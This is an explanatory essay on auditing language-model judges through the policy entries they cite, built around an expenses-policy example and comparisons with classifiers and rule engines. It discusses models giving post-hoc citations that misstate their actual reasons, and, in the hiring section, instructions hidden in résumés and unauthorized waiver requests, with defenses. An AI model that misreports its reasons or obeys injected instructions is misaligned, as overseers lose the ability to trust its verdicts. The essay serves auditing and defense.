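# Auditing a language model's verdict by the document entries it cites

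## The claim and the premises it rests on

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. Companies and researchers use these models to judge cases against written rules, such as whether a post breaks a forum's policy, whether a student's answer meets a marking scheme, or whether an employer should refund an expense. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge". In one common version, the model receives the facts of a case and a fixed document divided into entries, then returns a verdict and cites the entries that justify it. Anyone who doubts the verdict can look up those entries, and much of the method's appeal comes from the claim that this makes every verdict auditable.

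The *reference document* is the fixed text, and an *entry* is any separately identifiable rule, criterion, principle or example in it. A *citation* is a statement in the model's output that a named entry justifies the verdict. The *auditor* is whoever checks the verdict afterwards, either a person or a system other than the model that judged.

Vendors already make the claim for their products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two freely downloadable models that label content under whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, promises that the model will "tell you why it made the decision it made". Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* describes a commercial reviewer that applies a company's written expense policy to every card transaction and reimbursement, cites "the exact policy text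 it relies on", and keeps a full audit trail. "Why it made" and "relies on" are claims about what caused the decision, and such a claim can be false even when the cited entry fits the case.

### How a model produces a verdict with citations

Setting up this kind of judge mostly means arranging text. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer puts the policy in the system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and the content to classify in the user message. The guide recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, ideally 400 to 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The instructions also set the format of the answer, which may be a single 0 or 1, or a structured record with fields for the verdict, the rule identifiers and a brief rationale.

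The reference document is only part of what the model receives. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for documenting language models used as judges. They list the role, instructions, criteria and their definitions, input and output as parts of the prompt, and also ask users to record the model's version and settings. Changing any of these may change the verdict even if the policy stays the same.

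Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general procedure as

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item to judge, C is the context around it (the document and the instructions), and ⊕ joins the two into one input. P_LLM is the probability distribution the model defines over possible continuations, and E, the evaluation, is the text it generates. The model is autoregressive, which means it generates each token from all the tokens before it, including its own earlier output.

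Nothing in the formula sets the citations apart from the rest of E. Suppose the output format puts the verdict v before the citations c. The model then generates the pair with probability

P(v, c | x, C) = P(v | x, C) · P(c | x, C, v)

The second factor is the probability of the citations given a verdict the model has already generated. OpenAI's guide recommends this order ("decide, then justify briefly"), and in its sample record the rule identifiers follow the verdict. An entry may well have shaped v through the first factor, since the entry is part of C. But the model generates the list of identifiers afterward, and it would produce some list whatever had shaped v. If the identifiers come first, they can influence the verdict, because the model generates the verdict from text that includes them. The verdict still depends on the whole input, including uncited entries.

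A citation is therefore an output, not a log of the computation. A program writes a log line when it executes the step that the line records, and a rule engine, which runs formally encoded rules, can log its rules the same way. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make the broader point in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates explanations of itself by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about how that process ran.

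Some models generate reasoning before they answer, and gpt-oss-safeguard puts it in a separate channel for the developer to read. Because this reasoning comes first, it can influence the verdict. But it is still generated text, and OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the supplied policy.

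The other refinement uses software to retrieve the text that the model's pointers refer to. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who use its Claude models, first divides each document into sentences by default. Developers can instead define their own blocks, which would suit a policy with numbered entries. The model outputs citations in a standard format, and the software parses them into locations and the text found there. The auditor gets the source's wording instead of a paraphrase, but the model's output still determines which passage is cited.

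Stated reasons still carry real information about a model's behaviour on average. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well predictor models could guess other models' behaviour with and without those models' own explanations. The explanations improved the guesses for every model in the study, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. But an auditor is assessing a single verdict, and an average gain in prediction doesn't show whether the citation attached to that verdict is informative.

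### An expenses policy with five entries

Consider a company whose expenses policy reads as follows.

- **E1.** The company does not reimburse taxi fares.
- **E2.** E1 does not apply to journeys starting after 22:00.
- **E3.** E2 does not apply if a company shuttle was available.
- **E4.** The company reimburses reasonable costs of meeting a client.
- **E5.** The company does not reimburse costs of personal convenience.

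An employee takes a taxi at 22:40 to meet a client at the airport, while a company shuttle is running. She claims the fare, and the company's system passes the policy and the claim to a language model. The model must return "reimburse" or "refuse" and name the entries that justify its answer.

The first three entries form a chain. E1 bars the fare, E2 lifts the bar because the journey began after 22:00, and E3 cancels E2 because of the shuttle, so E1 applies again. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules of this form, "A is required UNLESS B applies, UNLESS C overrides B". One model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 61 of 68 scenarios correctly on an invented spacecraft-certification statute in March 2026, and most of its failures had disappeared by April under the same model name. The researchers work for a company that is deploying a rule engine for such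 decisions, so they have an interest in finding failures. Their April results are evidence against any claim that current models can't handle nested exceptions, but they give an auditor no reason to assume that a given model followed the chain.

The journey was to meet a client, so E4 supports payment if the taxi was a reasonable cost. Because a shuttle was running, a manager might instead call the taxi a personal convenience and apply E5. "Reasonable" is open-ended, and no entry ranks E4 against E1. OpenAI's guide advises policy writers to state which rule takes precedence in a conflict, but this policy does so only for the taxi rules.

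The model might therefore return "refuse, citing E1 and E3", "reimburse, citing E4", or "reimburse, citing E2 and E4", and each looks plausible at first.

### Three readings of the claim

Suppose the model returns "refuse, citing E1 and E3", and the company tells the employee that she can have the verdict audited. The company could mean that an auditor can defend the verdict from the document, by finding a sound argument from the cited entries and the facts to the refusal. There is such an argument here, because the shuttle removes the late-night exception and so the ban on taxi fares applies. But "reimburse, citing E4" can also be defended if a taxi to the airport is a reasonable cost of meeting a client, so opposite verdicts on the same claim can both pass this audit.

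Several arguments can also support the same verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a check in which two of its authors, working blind, labelled synthetic applications with the right decision and the clauses that decided it. They sometimes disagreed about the clauses, partly because several sets of clauses supported the same outcome. Even when people do the judging, a sound argument for a verdict may not be the one that produced it.

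The employee probably wants to know whether she is owed the money, not just whether the refusal can be defended. That depends on whether the refusal is correct, meaning that the document requires it and any competent reader who applied all of the document would have to refuse. An argument for the company doesn't settle this if there is an equally good one for her.

On the remaining reading, the cited entries explain why the model gave the verdict. This reading concerns the model directly and the policy only indirectly. It matters to anyone who has to predict how the system will handle the next expense claim. For example, Ramp's reviewer can receive an employee's department, role and office location, and can use recent expense history as context. Nothing in Ramp's documentation suggests that these details distort its recommendations. But if a refusal did depend on someone's department, E1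 and E3 would justify it just as well, and an auditor who checked only that justification would not discover the department's influence.

Administrative lawyers have long used similar distinctions. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on their work to separate three properties of a recorded decision: whether the reasons are adequate for a reader's purposes, whether the record is true to how the decision came about (fidelity), and whether the decision was right on its merits. These correspond roughly to defence, explanation and correctness. Brandes notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union treats an inadequate statement of reasons as a defect separate from any error of substance. American courts judge an agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted, and they distrust reasons it supplies later. That timing rule offers little protection here, because a model can reach a verdict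 on other grounds and still attach a plausible citation in the same response. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports this pattern, known as post-rationalization, in question-answering systems.

If the defence of a verdict holds, people may not need an explanation of how the model reached it. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, not as accounts of how it reached its answer. That seems right when a person then decides the matter afresh, but much less so when the verdict takes effect automatically, as when a Ramp customer lets the software approve expenses. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

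### Five premises

Behind the three readings lie five premises.

1. The cited entries exist and support the verdict.
2. The citations leave out nothing decisive.
3. The model based the verdict on the cited entries.
4. The document settles the case.
5. An auditor can check all this.

Premise 1 concerns whether the entries and the facts support the verdict itself. It is easy to check only the individual statements by mistake. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of advice that cites a procedural rule with a 30-day limit. The advice passes a sentence-by-sentence check because the rule does contain that limit, but the final advice is broader than the cited proposition. Similarly, in the expenses case, a model could cite E2 for the true statement that the taxi ban does not apply after 22:00 and conclude that the company must pay. E2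 alone does not support that verdict, because it only lifts a ban and creates no right to payment.

"Reimburse, citing E2 and E4" repairs that fault, since E2 lifts the ban and E4 gives a reason to pay. But the verdict omits E3, which puts the ban back in force, so the two entries make a good case only when read by themselves. Premise 2 rules out this kind of omission. Premise 4 can fail even when premise 2 holds. If a model cited all five entries, it would omit nothing, but the auditor still couldn't tell from the policy whether E4 or E1 takes priority.

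Only premise 3 concerns a cause. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement. Separating the second and third conditions helps in auditing, because either can hold without the other. A model might refuse the fare because of some pattern from its training and then cite E1 and E3, which do support refusal. Or it might misread E2 as a ban on late journeys, refuse for that reason and cite E2. That citation would truthfully report the model's reason but would not justify the verdict.

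| Reading | What the auditor wants to establish | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A sound argument leads from the cited entries to the verdict | 1 and 5 |
| Correctness | The document permits no other verdict | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Explanation | The cited entries were among the causes of the verdict | 3 and 5 |

A verdict can be correct even when its citations are poor. Premise 1 appears in the second row because the claim is about auditing a verdict through the entries it cites, and an auditor who ignores those entries and works through the whole policy is judging the case again. The table also has no row in which success on one reading establishes the explanation, since an auditor could prove that the policy requires refusal without learning anything more about why the model refused.

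Premise 5 appears in every row, but its requirements differ. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three synthetic decision records and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every version with a required field deleted and accepted all the others, and a false record passed even his fuller set of mechanical checks. He planted the defects himself, so the results don't measure how often real records go wrong, but they illustrate a division of labour that also applies to the taxi claim. A short script can confirm that the policy contains an entry called E3, but someone has to read E1 and E3 against the facts to see whether they justify a refusal. Whether those entries caused the refusal is a question of what Brandes calls fidelity, and answering it takes evidence from outside the record.

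The auditor also needs the text that the model was given. Ramp converts a customer's expense policy into a separate structured text for the model, and later edits to that text do not change the handbook that employees see and sign. An auditor who opens the handbook may be checking citations against wording that the model never received. Ramp's activity feed records which version of the policy the software used, so an auditor with access to the feed and to that version can avoid this problem.

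## How a cited verdict differs from a black-box score and a rule engine

An auditor can compare a citation with the policy only because the model received the policy as input. Many automated judges receive no policy, and others run the rules as code. Suppose the company tries three systems on the 22:40 taxi claim.

- A classifier trained on several thousand past claims returns 0.83, its estimate of the probability that a manager would refuse.
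- A language model that receives the policy and the claim returns "refuse, citing E1 and E3".
- A program in which someone has encoded the five entries returns "refuse" and a trace of the rules it executed.

If the company treats any score above 0.8 as a refusal, the employee gets the same answer from all three systems, but they differ in what she and an auditor can do with that answer.

| | Trained classifier | Language model given the policy | Rule engine |
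|---|---|---|---|
| Where the policy resides | In the model's weights, as a pattern inferred from past decisions | In the text of the prompt | In code that someone translated from the text |
| Effect of editing an entry | None until someone retrains the model | The next case runs on the new text, but the verdict may not follow it | The new rule governs every case once someone has encoded it |
| What the employee can contest | The facts and the outcome | The facts, the choice of entries and their application | The facts, the answers to open-ended questions and the translation |
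| Is the stated reason the computation? | The system states no reason | Not necessarily | Yes |

### A score learned from past decisions

According to OpenAI, developers build a traditional safety classifier by collecting thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, labelled under a written policy, and training the classifier to separate them. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", and training fits it to whatever the items with the same label have in common.

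In the expenses version, the labels are managers' past decisions. If managers usually refused late taxis when a shuttle was running, training may produce something that behaves like E3. If they refused more claims from the sales team, training may also produce a tendency to refuse that team's claims. The employee sees a score of 0.83 in either case.

Deleting E3 from the policy leaves the score at 0.83, because the policy is not an input to the classifier. To make the classifier reflect the change, the company would have to gather decisions made under the new rule and retrain it. The employee can dispute the facts, or argue from the handbook that the company owes her the fare, but she can't find a mistake in the classifier's reason because it doesn't give one. An auditor with access to the classifier could resubmit the claim with a different department and see whether the score changes, but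 the employee can't do this with only a refusal letter.

A verdict can be just as opaque even when the model has the policy. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard may return just a 0 or 1, a format OpenAI suggests when speed matters more than understanding the decision.

A score can remain a black box even when its criteria are written down. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) studied relevance judging, where a model rates how well a passage answers a search query. They criticize such judging for often operating as a "black box" and propose a rubric whose rules "make decisions auditable". OpenAI's o1 model drafted the rubric from labelled examples, so people can read and edit a standard that a classifier would have stored in its weights. But the experiments measured agreement with human labels, not whether the rubric helped anyone find errors. On the full four-point relevance scale, agreement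 was between 0.20 and 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version that applies the rubric directly still outputs a number from 0 to 3 for each passage.

### A policy supplied with the case

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the policy as input each time it runs on a case, so a developer can revise the policy and run the same content again at once. The company could delete E3 and rerun last month's taxi claims the same day to see which verdicts changed.

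Because the policy is separate text, it can also move between models. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a filter for sensitive data in prompts to coding agents, ran four models, one each from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic, on the same 927 prompts with the same policy file. Its primary classifier was still the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier.

Past decisions still shape a model of this kind. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained on policy-labelling tasks by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. This training is meant to teach the model to apply any policy it is given. But where a policy says only "reasonable", as E4 does, the model has to rely on its training to judge whether a taxi fare is reasonable.

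The developer can also set the effort of the model's visible reasoning to low, medium or high. OpenAI did not directly optimize this reasoning or train the model to make it look acceptable, so OpenAI warns that the reasoning may stray from the supplied policy.

Some newer designs keep the citation but drop the visible reasoning. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a small guardrail model that reasons in ten internal vectors, which nobody can read as text, and then prints only a verdict and the numbers of the violated policy items. It ran about 11 times faster than a comparable model with written reasoning, and Li and colleagues say the format preserves auditability. An auditor could check the cited item against the content, but could not see how the model applied it.

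### How accurate the document-reading models are

In its internal evaluation, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger safeguard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 46.3%, and the 20b version scored 43.6%. OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The gpt-oss models, from which the safeguard models derive, scored about 32%.

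All-or-nothing scoring lowers these figures. If errors under different policies were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right in 48% of cases. OpenAI does not state how many policies each case involved, so readers cannot convert 46.3% into a per-policy accuracy. The evaluation also covers only labels, so a model could label every post correctly, cite the wrong rule each time, and still get full marks.

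*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot and asked for the exact set of rules each violated, which amounts to asking for citations. Each conversation came with three policies. The first had about 16 independent rules. The second had about 29, including exceptions that waive other rules and conditions that tighten them. The third had about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten using invented concepts so that models could not rely on what they already knew about safety.

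The models either received the whole policy or judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already assembled. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model named exactly the right set.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
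| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

The safeguard model almost never named the right set once rules could modify one another, but it recovered to 42.3% when someone else had worked out which rules belonged together. So most of its difficulty with exceptions came from combining rules, which the chain from E1 to E3 requires. GPT-5.5 lost much less accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. In the expenses case, a model might apply E3 to a claim that mentions the shuttle only to say it had broken down.

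These scores probably understate how well the models would do on the company's policy. A typical conversation violated about six rules, and a single mistake made the whole case count as wrong, whereas the expenses policy has only five entries. Some of the counted errors may also be errors in the answer key, which came from majority votes among language models, though human experts agreed with it more than 90% of the time on the samples they reviewed. Letting a model work in steps also helped. On a smaller sample with exceptions and conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 33.3% to 41.1% when it ran inside Claude Code, a tool for multi-step work. Still, gpt-oss-safeguard would not have given reliable rule numbers for a policy full of exceptions.

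A classifier that gives no reasons may be right more often than a model that cites entries. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. A company with a long archive of well-decided claims might get more correct verdicts from the system that outputs only a score of 0.83 than from the one that cites E1 and E3.

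Reading a policy also takes more time and computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines, and safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In such a setup, whether a case gets a reasoned verdict depends on an unexplained score.

### A program that executes the rules

In the summer of 1983, researchers at Imperial College London translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that a computer could execute (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). They used the form of logic behind the programming language Prolog, in which each rule reads "A if B and C". To establish A, the program tries to establish B and then C, using other rules, stored data, a calculation or a question to the user for each.

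In one sample session, the user asks whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for Peter's place of birth, his father's name and his father's status. If the user types "why" instead of answering, it displays the rule it is testing. It concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1.1. If the user then types "how", it prints the rule from which it deduced this and the conditions it established, and the user can ask "how" again about any of those conditions.

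A rule engine's trace is exact because it lists the steps of the proof the engine constructed to reach its answer. If a rule in the trace had been different, the step that used it would have been different too.

Sergot and colleagues handled exceptions as negated conditions, and the expenses policy fits the same pattern:

```
reimburse   if  the cost is for meeting a client       (E4)
            and the cost is reasonable
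            and not barred
barred      if  the cost is a taxi fare                (E1)
            and not lifted
barred      if  the cost is for personal convenience   (E5)
lifted      if  the journey started after 22:00        (E2)
            and not cancelled
cancelled   if  a company shuttle was available        (E3)
```

Here "not" means that every attempt to prove the condition fails. The shuttle was available, so "cancelled" succeeds. That makes "lifted" fail, so "barred" succeeds through E1 and "reimburse" fails. No other rule leads to reimbursement, so the program refuses it.

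The "and not barred" in the third line gives E1 priority over E4, a ranking that the programmer supplied and the policy doesn't contain. Without that line, the program pays any reasonable cost of meeting a client, including this taxi, and its trace is just as exact. The employee could accept every step of the refusal and still object that the program applies a rule the company never adopted.

The program's handling of "not" adds another assumption, that anything it cannot prove is false. If nobody has entered the shuttle timetable and the program does not prompt for it, the program treats "cancelled" as false and applies the late-night exception.

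### Disputes about the translation

The nationality program involved many choices of this kind. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Sergot and colleagues had to decide when such a child becomes a citizen. They thought the Act pointed to the date of birth, but they chose the date of discovery because nobody could expect to know exactly when the child was born.

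They also found that the obvious encoding of "unless the contrary is shown" produced the opposite of the Act's intended result. When both parents were unknown, the program could not prove that the child had a qualifying parent, so it concluded that the child had none and withheld citizenship. The researchers noticed and rewrote the rule, but the trace of the faulty version would have looked as orderly as any other.

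They acknowledged that this can happen because, although a programmer can derive a program rigorously from a specification, there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves", which here are the encoded rules. They worked by trial and error, revising earlier rules as later sections of the Act revealed gaps. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help.

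Editing the rules was laborious too. To handle a section on children whose parents marry after the birth, they had to add a date to parenthood and change every rule with a condition about a parent. They wrote that whether an amendment was easy to make was "largely a matter of luck". A company that amends a policy for a language model only has to edit a sentence.

The program did not define vague terms. The Act requires "good character" in some cases, and the simplest way to handle this was to give a conditional answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment by a research project on law and computation, points out that only courts and tribunals can settle such terms with authority. It adds that the program contains no case law, and that a user can judge its output only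 against a court's understanding of the Act. E4 has the same problem, because someone must enter whether the taxi was reasonable, and the expenses program's trace will show that answer without any grounds for it.

Some critics rejected the whole idea of encoding law as rules. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) revisits his 1980s attack on logic programming. He argues that the researchers never justified reading a statute as a set of "if ... then" statements, and that doing so strips legislation of the social context in which judges interpret it. Morris (2020), in a University of Alberta thesis, replies that most criticisms of legal expert systems in general lose their force if an encoding is presented as one interpretation of the law, not necessarily the correct one.

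Morris's position suits an expenses policy better than a statute, because the company wrote the policy and can announce that the encoded version, including the ranking, is the official one. Parliament's drafters cannot do that for a program written by academics. But an employee who filed a claim before the announcement could fairly say she relied on the English text.

### What a citation adds and what it lacks

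The verdict "refuse, citing E1 and E3" gives the employee specific grounds to contest, which a score of 0.83 does not. She can reply that E3 doesn't apply because the shuttle didn't serve the terminal where her client was waiting, or that the model should have considered E4. She can do this without knowing what caused the verdict, because E1 and E3 are the grounds the company has given for refusing her. The company can also edit the standard. If it adds the sentence "E1 takes priority over E4", the policy settles that conflict for the next claim, without a programmer privately choosing the ranking.

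A language model lacks the rule engine's fixed connection between the cited rule and the result. If an auditor deletes E3 from the program and runs the claim again, "cancelled" fails, "lifted" succeeds, nothing in E1 bars the fare, and the program must pay if the user has entered that the cost was reasonable and not a matter of personal convenience. A language model that receives the policy without E3 may still refuse. When Li and colleagues deleted only the rules that unsafe content violated, the verdict changed to "safe", as it should have, in 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail model, and in 64% for the general model Qwen3-4B, or 82% with written reasoning switched on. These models are small and larger ones may do better, but an auditor would have to test each one, whereas in the rule engine the correct change follows from how the program works.

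## Whether the cited entry exists and supports the verdict

Unlike a rule engine, which can report only the rules encoded in it, a language model can cite an entry E7 that the expenses policy does not contain, or misquote E2. An auditor therefore first checks that each cited entry exists and that the model quoted it correctly, then checks whether the model got the facts of the claim right. Only then is it worth asking whether the entries and the facts together justify the verdict.

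Suppose the taxi left at 21:40 instead of 22:40, no shuttle was running, and the model returns "reimburse, citing E2 and E4". It quotes E2 accurately: "E1 does not apply to journeys starting after 22:00." But the journey started before 22:00, so E2 does not lift the taxi ban, whether or not E4 justifies reimbursement by itself. The model has a fact wrong if its rationale gives the departure time as 22:40, and its reasoning is wrong if it gives 21:40 but still relies on E2. An auditor who only compares the quotation with the policy will miss both mistakes.

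### What a program can check

A short script can look up every identifier the model cites. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes *DR Tulu*, a project that trains models to write research reports, gives this check as a formula:

R = |I ∩ K| / |I|

Here I is the set of identifiers the model cited and K is the set of identifiers in the store of sources. If a model cites E1, E3 and E7 but the policy has no E7, it scores 2/3. Computing this score doesn't require reading the entries. To measure support, the same project uses a second language model to rate whether the cited text supports a claim fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0).

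A script can also compare a quotation with the entry it came from. This catches a model that misquotes E2 as covering journeys "ending after 22:00", but not one that cuts a quotation short. "The company reimburses reasonable costs" matches the opening of E4 word for word, but leaves out the condition that matters, "of meeting a client". Displaying the whole entry next to the verdict is an easy way to solve this.

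Developers can also restrict the citation field to E1 through E5 by blocking, as the model generates the field, any token that would lead to a different identifier. The model then can't cite an invented entry, but where it would have written E7, it may instead cite a real entry that is irrelevant to the case. The format should therefore let the model return an empty list.

These checks work so well because the reference document is short and fixed. If a citation doesn't match any of the five numbered entries, the cited entry doesn't exist. In the open literature, it is hard to establish even that a cited work exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a test on 50 citations in which a structured lookup agreed with human labels only 46% of the time. Adding a language model as a judge raised agreement to 96%, but 88% of the citations were real, so a program that called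 all of them real would have scored 88%.

### What remains after the easy errors

Banks' monitoring software produces many money-laundering alerts, and analysts decide which to dismiss, monitor or escalate. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system that uses a language model to make this decision and cite its evidence. The system first retrieves policy passages, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, each with its own identifier. The model must cite at least one of these items in every paragraph of its rationale. A program then checks that the identifiers exist and that amounts and dates match the evidence, and returns any errors to the model for correction.

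Torres and colleagues compared a version without retrieval, a version with retrieval, and the full system, which also reran the model on altered cases to see whether its decision and citations changed sensibly.

| Measure | No retrieval | With retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Numerical inconsistency | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
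| Policy hallucination | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Precision of escalations | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the retrieved evidence. The version without retrieval saw only a summary of the alert and some of the transactions, so part of the rise from 0.62 to 0.96 comes from giving the model documents to cite. A model with the whole expenses policy in its prompt already has those documents. Torres and colleagues write that they applied the checking program to every version that used a language model, but they do not explain why more than a third of the identifiers were still invalid in the version without retrieval. A company can be stricter and withhold any verdict with an identifier that fails the lookup.

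Evidence support improved less, and the measure is weaker than its name suggests. It is the share of sentences in the rationale whose cited evidence contains the names and figures they mention. In the expenses case, the sentence "Under the 22:00 rule, the company must pay this fare" would pass with a citation to E2 because "22:00" appears there. The sentence is still wrong, because E2 only lifts a ban. We therefore cannot tell from a score of 0.88 how many rationales justified their decisions, and 12% of sentences failed even this easy test.

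The bottom row gives the share of escalated alerts that were labeled suspicious. In the full system, 98% of the cited identifiers were valid, yet 47% of the escalations were wrong. Torres and colleagues used synthetic data and did not name their models, so the exact rates may not carry over to a bank or an expenses department. But the gap makes sense, because a model can easily cite a real identifier when it has been given the evidence.

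### Facts from the case record

The checks so far test whether the model gets the reference document wrong, but the model can also misreport the case. Hiring is a convenient setting for studying this because researchers can write the résumés themselves and know exactly which qualifications each one contains. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 job roles. Fifteen domain experts reviewed the job descriptions and the paired versions of the résumés. Besides testing the models' decisions, Roy and colleagues examined whether the qualifications and reasons the models reported agreed with the résumé and with the permissions in force, such as who could waive a requirement. They call this agreement "fidelity" and do not claim that it reveals the model's internal computation, which is the question behind premise 3.

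In the tests, decisions and stated reasons often diverged. Some tests included attempts to manipulate the model, such as a recruiter asking it to waive a requirement without the authority to do so, or a candidate hiding instructions in a résumé. Successful attacks could leave the decision, the list of qualifications and the reasons inconsistent with one another. These inconsistencies also appeared when the decision stayed the same, so an auditor who checks only for changed decisions would miss them.

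Expense claims have the same weakness, because the person who wants the money supplies much of the record. An employee might write in the comments box, "No shuttle tonight, and finance has approved this fare." Someone can check whether the shuttle was running, but writing that finance approved the fare doesn't authorize it. Roy and colleagues found that marking which text carried instructions, and giving the model explicit permission rules, could reduce compliance with instructions hidden in résumés from about 96% to below 6%, and with unauthorized requests from insiders from about 65% to 1%. A company could similarly label the comments box as unverified evidence and record approvals in a separate field that employees can't edit.

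A model can also report the record accurately and still be wrong about what happened. Suppose the taxi leaves at 21:40 and arrives at 22:10, and the receipt shows only the time of payment. If the model writes "the receipt is timed at 22:10", a program that compares times will pass the statement because it matches the receipt. The model may then apply E2 as if the journey had begun at 22:10. To catch the error, someone has to notice that E2 depends on the start of the journey and get that time from the taxi company. Similarly, if the claim form doesn't mention the shuttle, the auditor needs the timetable and perhaps a record of whether the shuttle ran that night.

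### When an entry supports a verdict

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses a standard definition of support from earlier work, in which evidence E supports a statement s if "according to E, s" is true. An attribution check applies this test to a statement and its cited source. Many automated checks use entailment, which holds when anyone who accepts the source must also accept the statement. An entailment model typically classifies each pair of texts by whether the source entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither.

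For a verdict, the source has to include the facts of the case. If F stands for the facts, C for the cited entries and v for the verdict, the auditor asks whether

C ∪ F entails v

Entries E1 and E3, together with the facts of the case (the taxi, the late start and the shuttle), support the verdict "refuse". Entry E2 and the same facts do not support "reimburse". The test is meaningless without the facts, because E2 alone cannot establish whether anyone's journey began after 22:00.

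A yes-or-no answer gives little information about why a citation fails. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels for the relation between a legal claim and its source. These labels can be applied fairly easily to the expenses policy.

| Label | When it applies | Example from the expenses policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The source states the claim and the case meets its conditions | E2 for "the taxi ban does not apply", when the taxi left at 22:40 and there was no shuttle |
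| Inferential | The claim follows through a definition, exception or cross-reference | E1 and E3 for refusing the 22:40 fare while the shuttle was running |
| Partial | The source supports a narrower claim, or only one of the conditions | E2 for "the company must pay" |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | E1 for "the company reimburses taxi fares" |
| No address | The source covers the topic but is silent on the claim | E3 for "the shuttle runs until midnight" |
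| Out of scope | The source does not govern the case | E2 as worded in a version that the company has since replaced |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none resolves the claim | E1 and E4 for either verdict |

A hurried reader is most likely to overlook problems in the "partial" and "no address" rows, because the cited entry is real and on the right subject. The label "unsettled" concerns the policy more than the citation, and belongs to premise 4.

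### Citing during the answer or afterwards

A model can cite as it answers, or a second step can add citations afterward. This choice might affect how often the citations are correct. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. It measures citation correctness, which combines the share of produced citations that were right with the share of right citations that the model produced. It also measures coverage, the share of the known correct citations that appeared in the response.

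On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, the most elaborate method for citing during the answer reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage. The corresponding method for citing afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. Across all methods and datasets, human reviewers found that every claim was properly backed in an average of 78% of responses cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during generation. But they also found fabricated or out-of-collection citations in 37% and 41% of responses, respectively. These rates are far higher than they should be for a policy with five fixed identifiers.

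Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, but their results are too uneven to settle whether that is the better choice. They conclude that retrieval improves citations on every dataset, yet in their table for ALCE, a question-answering benchmark, correctness for citing afterwards drops from 0.881 without retrieval to 0.340 with it. Citing afterwards also risks post-rationalization, because the second step looks for entries to fit a finished verdict. Their measures don't cover this risk.

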